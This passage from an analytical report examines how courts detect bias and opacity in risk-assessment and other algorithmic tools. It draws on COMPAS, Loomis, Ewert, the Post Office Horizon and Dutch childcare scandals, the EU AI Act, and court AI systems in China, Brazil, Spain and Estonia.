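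Buying saves a court this work, but the vendor may keep the formula secret. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, a legal analysis that makes proposals for Ukraine, recommends that courts secure audit rights when they buy AI systems and invest early in the capacity to evaluate them. It bases this advice on legal duties and past cases, and does not compare courts that followed it with courts that didn't. Courts need both, because audit rights are of little use to a court with nobody who can read the results.

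A published tool that many counties use may be the best option for a small court, because it avoids the problem of secrecy and makes it easier for counties to pool their data. At least 35 California counties used the PSA by 2025, compared with the five in the 2021 validation (Center for Effective Public Policy, 2025). But a county that adopts the PSA because others have validated it still has to check its own data entry, its definition of a violent offence and its release conditions matrix.

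The same is true of a commercial product. If Allegheny County had bought a perfect formula for its child-welfare hotline and connected it to the same faulty database queries, families would still have received wrong scores.

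## Can courts find out that a tool is biased or opaque?

A judge with the jail record can catch a wrongly counted court date in a single file, but she can't tell from one file whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, because error rates can only be measured across many cases. Detecting that kind of bias requires outcomes for many defendants, some access to how the tool works and a reason to challenge it. Courts rarely have all three, and in the best-known disputes journalists, prisoners and groups of litigants raised concerns first.

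### Why one judge cannot see the pattern

Suppose a tool labels 45% of harmless black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of harmless white ones. If a judge could follow up 20 harmless defendants from each group, she would expect to find nine wrong labels in the first group and about five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would need about 40 from each group before chance became an unlikely explanation. She would also have to wait two years to learn who had been harmless, and she could not learn this about the people she had jailed.

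Published research often can't answer her question either. A 2013 review of 19 American risk assessment instruments found that each had usually been tested in only one or two US studies, often run by the tool's own developers. One of the review's authors told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that she could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias.

Studies also tend to report how well a tool ranks people by risk, rather than whether its percentages are right. If a tool gives a group of defendants a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% of them should reoffend. Researchers call this calibration, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it. A tool can therefore rank people fairly well and still overstate everyone's risk.

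### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, then matched them by name and birth date with about 80,000 criminal records. They chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, and they counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

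| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get the higher-risk label. Northpointe's figures were also correct, but it relied on the last row, which shows that the label was right about equally often for both groups.

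Invented numbers show why. A tool scores two groups of 200 people, and more people reoffend in Group A than in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 60 | 24 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Predictive value (labels that were right) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 60% | 60% |
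| False-positive rate (harmless people labelled high risk) | 40% | 10% |

The tool treats the groups identically on two measures, yet a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to get the label. The measures depend on one another:

- false-positive rate = share of reoffenders caught × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong labels ÷ right labels)

The false-positive rate is 60% × 1 × 2/3, or 40%, for Group A and 60% × 1/4 × 2/3, or 10%, for Group B. The last term depends only on the tool's predictive value. If the tool has the same predictive value in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, the false-positive rates must differ whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the tool produces no false positives at all.

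A court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but only by giving up something else. To bring Group A's rate down to 10% while keeping the same predictive value, the tool could label only 25 people there, 15 rightly and 10 wrongly. It would then catch 15% of the reoffenders in Group A and 60% in Group B. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) is one of the papers best known for this result.

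The same formula shows that part of the Broward gap was unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different rates. Even with equal predictive value and an equal share of reoffenders flagged in each group, black defendants' false-positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, a difference that the reoffending rates did not make inevitable.

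The choice between these measures is a value judgment. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica contrasted the view of the customers, mainly judges, with that of defendants wrongly labelled as future criminals. A judge wants to know how often the label is right, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to receive it. Statistics can't settle which question matters more, so a legislature or a court has to decide which errors are most serious in law. The reoffending rates can also be challenged, since they partly reflect where police make arrests.

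Outside checks can also contain mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica's reporters had assembled their two-year data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected predictive values but had little effect on the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding held. Another researcher found the error in the same public data, but only three years later, so a judge weighing the article in 2016 could not have known about it.

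### What secrecy hid

ProPublica found the disparity without seeing Northpointe's formula. Anyone who has the scores and outcomes can measure a tool's errors, so trade secrecy alone does not prevent a court from learning that a tool is biased.

Northpointe gave reporters the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. As ProPublica pointed out, this meant that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. Without the calculations, nobody outside the company could tell whether dropping one question would reduce the disparity, or how much accuracy would be lost.

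Secrecy also makes it harder to contest an individual score. A defendant can dispute the facts in his file, but he can't dispute how the tool weighted them if nobody will show him the weights. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) argues that errors in opaque systems are hard to detect because they may come from associations nobody knows the system has made.

### Loomis and the trade secret

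Seven weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS charts that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

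Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including how many times he had been arrested before (12). The court said he could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other evidence contradicted the scores.

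This answer covers errors in the data but not errors in the formula. If Loomis had really been arrested 11 times, he could have said so, but he could not have found out whether the correction changed his score, or whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court approved the use of gender without deciding who was right, because it thought either method would make the scores more accurate. A separate version for women existed, but Broward County did not use it. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge there who took "high risk" to mean the same thing for both would have overestimated the women's risk.

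The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the community can safely supervise an offender. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

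- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
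- the tool was meant for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

In experiments, such warnings did not change lay people's decisions, and the case itself gives further reason to doubt that they are enough. Loomis's report already stated that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in sentencing, and the judge cited "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" among his reasons for ruling out probation.

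The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless concluded that the sentencing judge had given the COMPAS scores "little or no weight". It relied mainly on his statement at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may have been right, since the other facts were serious, but anchoring makes it hard for a judge to know this about himself. The requirement that judges give independent reasons has a similar weakness, because almost any judge can name other factors that support a sentence, and the score then looks harmless. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

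The justices had trouble understanding the tool they were ruling on. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Northpointe had an obvious financial interest, but the court could have allowed for that, and it cited the company's publications anyway. The court also described conflicting studies from New York, California and Florida, then said it was in no position to judge their scientific reliability. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to evaluate a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in every case, but they seem unlikely to manage this if the state's highest court could not.

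*Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (Gentile, 2026) distinguishes courts' role as users of technology from their role as regulators of it. In Wisconsin the two roles overlapped. The Supreme Court's planning committee had promoted evidence-based sentencing since 2004, and the court's opinion described the state as a leader in it. The justices were therefore not complete outsiders to the policy, though this doesn't show that they were biased.

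### Ewert and the missing research

Two years later, Canada's highest court considered a very similar gap in the evidence. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner serving two life sentences challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service considered the results when deciding his security level, whether to grant him escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

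Ewert's expert witness, a psychology professor, testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people because of cultural differences. According to the judgment, he could not say whether the effect was "subtle and tolerable" or "profound and intolerable". The service's former head of research acknowledged that it had known of these concerns since 2000. The service had not studied whether the five tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, though it had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners as a result.

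The outcome depended on what Ewert had to prove. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this test by seven votes to two. It held that Ewert only had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the tools were accurate. In practice, this meant pointing to some reason for doubt that the service had ignored.

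The service argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, so it had to copy a test score correctly but not check that the test worked. The two dissenting judges agreed. The majority replied that the service valued these tools because scientists could validate them, and declared that the service had broken the law and would have to research the tools' validity for Indigenous prisoners to keep using them.

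| | Loomis | Ewert |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the tool | A sentencing judge | The prison service |
| Gap in the evidence | No validation on a Wisconsin population | No validation on Indigenous prisoners |
| Legal basis | Constitutional right to due process | Statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy |
| What the challenger had to show | That the judge had relied on something improper | That the service had reason for doubt and did not act on it |
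| Result | Sentence upheld, written warnings required | Breach declared, research required for continued use |

The Wisconsin court said that jurisdictions using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but it let judges use COMPAS without the missing study as long as they were told about it. The Canadian court told the prison service to do the research it lacked, and only that approach produces the evidence a later judge would need.

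Ewert won because Parliament had already given the prison service the job of checking its tools, not simply because Canada's judges were more sceptical of algorithms. All nine judges rejected his claims that the tools violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality. On equality, they found no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. When he relied on the constitution, as Loomis had, he faced the same difficulty of proving a harm that nobody had measured. A state that wants its tools tested may therefore achieve more by writing that duty into law than by hoping for bolder judges.

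Even so, the correction took eighteen years of litigation (Matychuk, *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*). The question went unanswered for so long because the only body with the prisoners' data had not studied it. Secrecy played no real part in the case, since experts on both sides could discuss the tools in detail.

### Horizon: each case on its own

Courts can be just as slow to correct errors caused by ordinary software when they see its results one case at a time, as they did in Britain's Post Office prosecutions. Those prosecutions did not involve a risk score or a recommendation to a judge.

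From 1999, the Post Office automated its branch bookkeeping with Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. The software recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it, responsible for the shortfall. People took every later step. Investigators questioned subpostmasters, and prosecutors, who often worked for the Post Office, charged them with theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people over about 15 years.

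English law made the software hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, was accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that she could not have a fair trial without more of Horizon's data, but the judge let the case continue. In 2010 a jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

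Many subpostmasters recalled that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. A judge who heard one case had no way of knowing otherwise, because she saw only one person with missing money and a system that seemed to work in thousands of other branches. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to avoid prison, which made the pattern even harder to see.

The pattern became visible when 555 claimants sued together. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court examined Fujitsu's internal records of known faults and ruled in December 2019 that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, chiefly because the Post Office had failed to investigate the software and disclose its problems. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. The criminal trials took place under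 the same legal system, but the *Bates* judge had hundreds of claimants, expert witnesses and the supplier's own fault records.

### The Dutch childcare benefit cases

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Some parents came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations that did not use the model. Officials decided to stop payments and reclaim them. The courts heard appeals against those decisions and received no score or recommendation.

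The model treated whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the Dutch data protection authority condemned this as discriminatory in 2020. Judges could hardly have discovered it from an appeal, because the file covered a family's childcare costs and not why an official had opened the case.

The other failure was easy to see. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs lost the entire benefit. If childcare cost €10,000 a year and the benefit covered €8,000, parents who could prove paying only €1,500 of their €2,000 share would have to repay all €8,000, not just an amount to match the missing €500. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading until October 2019, and district courts generally followed it.

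A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administrative courts shared responsibility for the injustice. In 2021 a working group of the district courts published a review of the courts' own role, *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank* ("Finding justice at the district court"), which acknowledged that judges had kept to a strict reading of the law for too long. The Council of State reached a similar conclusion about itself. These reviews are unusually candid for courts, though they came only after the scandal had brought down the government.

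Better access to the algorithm would have exposed the discrimination but would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which judges could see in every file. Judges applied the rule out of respect for the higher court and for consistency between cases, values that normally make courts fairer. The same values could keep a bad tool in use if a higher court had once approved it.

### What European law now requires

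The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to make the necessary evidence available before a dispute begins. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. This category excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. A separate high-risk entry covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess how likely someone is to offend or reoffend. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

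Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and tell users how accurate the system is, including, where appropriate, for particular groups. This is much closer to what Loomis lacked than a warning label is. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The awareness requirement on its own may achieve little, for the same reasons as the Wisconsin warnings. The duty to provide trained people with real authority is more promising, but the Act doesn't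 specify how much time a judge needs or who should pay for the training.

These duties do not yet apply to courts. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which covers judicial uses, and 2 August 2028, which covers AI built into regulated products. This timetable was still in place in early October 2026.

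The Act will also leave out some of the tools and failures that matter to courts. A simple points table like the PSA's may not count as an AI system at all, though it can be biased in the same way as a complex one. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so it would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, but it would not have covered Horizon's bookkeeping. National authorities will supervise high-risk systems in the justice sector, but the Act forbids them to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. If an authority finds that a tool is biased, a judge will still have to decide how that affects the defendant's case.

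## Do the findings hold in other countries' courts?

Almost all research data on judges and risk scores comes from the United States, where voters elect many state judges and neighbouring counties may use different tools. Courts elsewhere have published a lot about their rules, software and how many cases they close, but very little about whether their judges notice a wrong recommendation.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026), a report for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, cites a 2023 catalogue of 97 AI tools in Ibero-American courts, 57 of them in Brazil and 23 in Spain, but describes the evidence on how AI affects judicial outcomes as scarce and inconclusive. It also notes that several judiciaries officially forbid machines to replace judges but let them decide simple, repetitive matters automatically. Official rules are therefore weak evidence of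 what courts do in practice.

| | American state courts | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| How judges get and keep their jobs | Voters elect many of them; other states appoint them | Career judges, whom court leaders and higher courts evaluate | Career judges, who enter by competitive examination |
| Who builds the tools | Foundations, companies and state agencies | Courts and technology companies | Mostly the courts themselves |
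| What a judge must do to depart from the tool | Usually nothing, or give a short reason | In some courts, justify the departure to court leaders | Nothing, but she must review any AI text before using it |
| What researchers or courts have measured | Adherence, overrides and sometimes accuracy | Acceptance of prosecutors' AI-supported recommendations; speed | How much staff use the tools; caseloads |

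Researchers know most about American judges, who can usually depart from a tool's recommendation with little consequence for themselves. They know much less about judges in China, who may face the most serious consequences for doing so.

### Similar cases and alerts in China

Chinese courts have been computerizing their work for about two decades, and since 2016 the Supreme People's Court has promoted what it calls smart courts. One of their main tools is the similar-case search, which finds past judgments in cases like the one before the judge. A judge who has never handled a particular kind of fraud can see how others punished it, and two people who committed the same offence are more likely to receive the same sentence.

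The search becomes a form of control when judges must run it and the court checks their drafts against the results. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes this arrangement, drawing on fieldwork and court documents. If a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or from the court's internal guidelines, the software raises an alert, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must justify the difference to the court's leaders before proceeding. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

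Under the official rule, however, AI may never decide a case in place of a judge, its results are for reference only, and users may decline to use it or stop at any time (Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

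But Article 5 also allows AI results to serve as a reference for supervising judges, and Article 10 directs courts to support software that warns of deviating judgments. The rules may therefore allow a judge to ignore the tool while her superiors use its output to check on her.

The Decoder, relaying reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes a stricter system in which judges must consult the AI and put written reasons in the file if they reject its advice. The December 2022 rule came after that report and may have relaxed the requirement, but Luo's more recent account suggests that a similar one survives in at least some courts.

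The Supreme People's Court has also claimed that AI has a role in every verdict, according to Chen, a South China Morning Post reporter. A court official explained that the system now reached every working judge's desk. This shows that judges can receive the system's output, but it doesn't show that the output influences them. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool also reached every judge's desk on a form, but most judges never noticed the form's label.

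### What a costly departure does to errors

Having to justify an override could make a court's decisions better or worse. In the opening example, two courts each override a tool in 300 of 1,000 cases. Suppose that having to explain overrides to a court leader makes the judges abandon half of them, both half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones.

| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Net gain over the tool |
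|---|---|---|---|
| Court A, free to depart | 160 | 140 | +20 |
| Court A, departure costly | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| Court B, free to depart | 60 | 240 | −180 |
| Court B, departure costly | 30 | 120 | −90 |

With the requirement, the skilled court makes ten fewer correct decisions and the unskilled court makes 90 more. If most judges override badly, as in the mid-Atlantic city, a system that discourages overrides may well produce more accurate decisions. The benefit would be larger if judges gave up mainly the overrides they could not defend.

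Judges might instead avoid rulings their leaders would dislike, and the software alerts in Chinese courts make this more likely because they compare a draft judgment with past judgments, not with the correct result. If courts in a province have long punished migrant workers too harshly for petty theft, a judge who passes the same harsh sentence gets no alert, while a judge who passes a fairer one has to explain herself. The alerts therefore help a court catch unusual errors but discourage its judges from correcting common ones.

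Luo reports that judges started with the outcomes the system recommended, then looked for precedents to support them. In one court in Jiangsu province, where software drafts whole judgments from templates, judges called the result "multiple-choice justice". *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) found that judges in the southern city of Shenzhen, by contrast, made their decision first, then had a language model write reasons for it, which they revised.

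Both accounts may be right, since they concern different courts and different software. Luo explains how the pressure works, but his evidence does not show how many judges yield to it. He does not give the number of interviews or count how often judges departed from a recommendation or backed down after an alert.

Researchers could use sentencing records to test whether judges avoid sentences that trigger software alerts. Suppose a court's software raises an alert when a sentence is more than 20% away from the average for similar cases. If the average is ten months, a sentence of seven or thirteen months would raise an alert, but one of eight or twelve would not. If judges were avoiding alerts, sentences of eight and twelve months would become more common after the court switched the alerts on, and sentences of seven and thirteen months would become rarer. Researchers would need to compare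 the periods before and after because judges already tend to choose round numbers such as twelve months. They still could not tell from the records whether the unusual sentences had been mistakes.

### Court leaders as supervisors

The alerts work within a hierarchy much older than the software. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, explains that court presidents and division chiefs used to have to approve judgments drafted by junior colleagues before the judgments took effect. This led to corruption and made it hard to tell who was responsible for a decision. Reforms that began in 2014 removed this power, required courts to record any intervention by a leader, and made judges answerable for life for the quality of their decisions.

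According to research that Papagianneas cites, judges then resisted their leaders more, because they would have to answer for the result themselves. The same accountability might encourage them to resist an algorithm, but it might equally push them towards its recommendation, since a decision is easier to defend ten years later if it matched a list of similar cases.

Court leaders still have to supervise four kinds of case:

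- disputes involving groups of people that may threaten social stability;
- difficult cases with a significant effect on society;
- cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one;
- cases in which somebody has accused the judge of violations.

A judge who departs from rulings in similar cases may therefore turn an ordinary case into one that her superiors must supervise. They can read the file, attend the hearing, ask her to report or reconsider, or send the case to a meeting of other judges for advice, but they are not allowed to rewrite the judgment. Most Chinese cases are routine, and a single judge decides them without this supervision.

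Software now helps leaders find the sensitive cases. In Jiangxi province, the high court's platform screens every new file, flags those that seem to need supervision and sends them to a leader, who must choose a response on the platform. A higher court can use the data to evaluate both judges and leaders. In the city of Yibin, the platform also records when a leader ignores a warning. If a judge misses a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until a leader has reviewed it.

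These systems record interference better than Virginia's pretrial agencies, where an officer could change an answer on a form without anybody knowing. But Papagianneas cites researchers who found that leaders avoided registering their interventions, lawful or not, because a record could trigger an investigation and damage everyone's career.

Jiangxi's high court admitted in its own report on the platform that some local courts hardly used it. First-instance judges were also reluctant to object when a higher court overturned a decision, although the platform invited them to reply. Some higher-court judges resented those who objected.

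This reluctance is the best available sign that hierarchy discourages disagreement, though the judges were deferring to human superiors, not a machine. They had good reason to be careful, because reversals lower a court's standing in performance evaluations. Court officials write such reports to present successful projects to other courts, so the problems they admit are more credible than the successes they claim. Papagianneas says the reports cannot show how the platforms have changed judges' behaviour.

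### Sentencing suggestions in Shanghai

The closest thing to an adherence rate in China comes from Shanghai's "206" system, which assists prosecutors and judges from pretrial detention to sentencing. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe its use in a theft case. The prosecutor enters the details, and the system compares the case with past verdicts across more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It then suggests a sentence, which the prosecutor can use in her recommendation to the judge.

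Wu and Lin analysed data from the city's prosecution service. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI assistance also took 23% less time.

Prosecutors may have used the system more in easy cases, which could explain the ten-point gap even if judges don't defer to the machine. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, regardless of how the prosecutor arrived at them. If 86% of the AI-supported recommendations and 52% of the others concerned simple cases, judges would accept exactly 75.8% of the AI-supported recommendations and 65.6% of the others. A larger share of simple cases would also explain at least some of the time saved.

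Even if the system caused the whole gap, judges might not be deferring to it. Its designers trained it on past verdicts, so it may help prosecutors propose what the judge would have chosen anyway. Judges may also be following the law, since Chinese courts are generally supposed to accept the prosecutor's recommendation when a defendant has pleaded guilty in return for leniency. Such cases make up 87% of criminal cases, according to Wu and Lin.

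The fieldwork suggests that the system influences prosecutors most directly. When prosecutors saw the suggested sentence first, they found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts called for a different one. The judge then receives a prosecutor's recommendation that incorporates the system's suggestion. She may think she is checking the prosecutor's judgment when the prosecutor exercised very little.

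The suggestion can also influence the defendant. A prosecutor may tell him that the system predicts a sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty. If he accepts and the judge agrees, the sentence matches the prediction and may later be counted as a correct prediction, though the match is weak evidence that the prediction was fair.

Defence lawyers are most likely to spot a mistake, but they have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor used it. If somebody failed to record that the victim had forgiven the accused, the lawyer could probably prove the forgiveness, but she would have no reason to unless she knew that the system took it into account and had it recorded wrongly. Wu and Lin recommend giving the defence access to the tools and having judges form an initial opinion before they consult them. Forming an opinion first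 would help less in Shanghai if the file that the judge reads first includes the prosecutor's recommendation, which is already based on the system.

Courts that use AI to save time may also leave judges less time to catch errors. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If they worked the same hours, they spent a third less time on each case. That does no harm if the software removed only typing and filing. The figures come from the Shenzhen court, which built the system, and they don't show which tasks took less time. Dozens more Chinese cities are due to receive the system.

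### Brazil's tools and its crowded courts

Brazil had about 83.8 million active court proceedings in 2023. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani chatbot of the same name, reports that each judge closes over 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each ruling, even before hearings and procedural orders.

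Courts have responded by building their own software. The Supreme Federal Court's VICTOR, introduced in 2019, checks whether an incoming appeal raises one of 28 established constitutional themes. It returns "inconclusive" for unclear cases, and a civil servant makes the final decision. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups appeals that raise the same legal question so that the court can settle them together. Newer systems draft rulings and summaries for judges to edit.

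Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises every court except the Supreme Federal Court, sets the rules on AI. Its first resolution on the subject, in 2020, barred AI from criminal sentencing and risk assessment. Resolution 615, which replaced it in 2025, forbids systems that predict reoffending from personality traits or behaviour. The American findings on bail scores therefore have no close counterpart in Brazil, where a judge is more likely to encounter an appeal that AI has sorted wrongly or a bad AI draft than a wrong risk score.

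Resolution 615 also requires human review before AI-generated text goes into a decision, forbids judges to ask a generative system what they should decide, and orders training for judges and staff. Ferrari, a federal judge, served in the working group that drafted it, so she knows the rules well but her view of them is not independent. The rules are stricter than most, but they don't add to the hour a judge has to read the file, check the draft and rule.

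The published figures on Athos measure how much people used it. The Superior Court of Justice used it for 40% of the new recurring legal questions that the court formally recognised in 2020 and 2021, and staff requests to use it rose by 211%. Staff who use it heavily may judge its output well or not at all. If Athos wrongly groups an appeal about pension arrears with appeals about pension eligibility, the appellant may receive a ruling on a question the appeal didn't raise. The court could measure resistance by sampling wrongly grouped appeals and counting how many its staff removed from the group.

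### Spain's prison tool and Estonia's robot judge

In Spain, the closest parallel to American risk assessment is RisCanvi, which Pizarro Zúñiga compares to COMPAS. Catalonia's prison service has used it since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Prison staff assess the prisoner, enter the answers and may change the risk level the software produces. The result informs their proposals on leave and parole. A specialised career judge decides on parole.

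An override rate for RisCanvi would therefore describe prison staff, not judges, and even for staff it would be hard to interpret. Staff who rarely changed the final level might be deferring to the software, or they might already have determined that level by choosing how to answer the questions, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did.

To measure the tool's influence on judges, researchers could compare parole decisions on either side of a risk-level boundary, as Albright did with bail in Kentucky. But staff also see the risk level and may change their proposal because of it, so researchers would have to compare only prisoners for whom staff made the same proposal. Even this comparison could mislead, because staff who recommend parole despite a high risk level probably know something good about the prisoner.

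Estonia's Ministry of Justice is not building an AI judge for small claims, according to *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023). The country often comes up in discussions of AI judges because news reports said it was building one. Cantero Gamito and Gentile summarise a March 2023 workshop where Estonian judges, officials and academics discussed the courts' digital systems. Representatives of the Supreme Court were broadly positive. Some lower-court judges said working on paper was still more efficient, partly because the court's information system kept failing and partly because judges distrusted digital systems.

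These judges were mostly talking about electronic files, not recommendations, and a workshop cannot show how common their views are. Still, the discussion suggests that lower-court judges in a career system don't automatically embrace what the top court likes. One participant also thought that digitalisation put peer pressure on judges and affected their decisions, so pressure to conform can come from colleagues as well as supervisors.

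### Do career judges defer more?

Career judges depend on their superiors for promotion, while elected judges depend on voters, so career judges seem more likely to follow a tool that their superiors have approved. There is some support for this in China, where judges may have to explain to the people who evaluate them why they did not follow a tool, and where first-instance judges were reluctant to argue with higher courts. The Dutch courts' long deference to the Council of State in the childcare benefit cases is also consistent with this.

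But working conditions vary widely among career judiciaries. Brazilian judges enter by examination, yet those in first-instance courts control their own staff, hearings and routines. Ferrari and colleagues report that many tried ChatGPT and similar products through personal subscriptions before the council had made rules for them. This shows that these judges act independently of the administration, but not that they resist the chatbot's influence. Whether a superior sees each departure from an algorithm's recommendation and can punish it probably matters more than how judges are appointed.

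Elections do not reliably produce independence from algorithms either. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges followed detention recommendations more closely just before a re-election vote. Elected judges may thus defer to an algorithm when voters are watching, while Chinese judges may do so when court leaders are watching, which could be all year. The pressure may also differ in direction, because voters tend to punish leniency, whereas an alert for unusual sentences can discourage leniency and severity equally.

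Nor is fear of blame confined to judges who face voters. Virginia's judges described it too, although the legislature chooses them.

Nobody has compared career and elected judges on the same recommendations, so the hypothesis is untested. Researchers could test it by giving judges in both systems identical files, some with planted errors, and telling a random half of each group that a superior or the public would see any departure from the recommendations. If career judges deferred more only when they were told this, supervision would be the cause. If they deferred more in either case, their training or selection would be a likelier explanation. Researchers could also check whether the watched judges corrected fewer errors, which matters more than how often they agreed with the tool.

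### Can central administrations audit tools better?

Central administrations are far better equipped to check a tool than a small American county like Modoc, which has four usable cases. Brazil's National Council of Justice has a national database, CODEX, that covers more than 337 million proceedings, enough to detect errors that affect even a small group of people.

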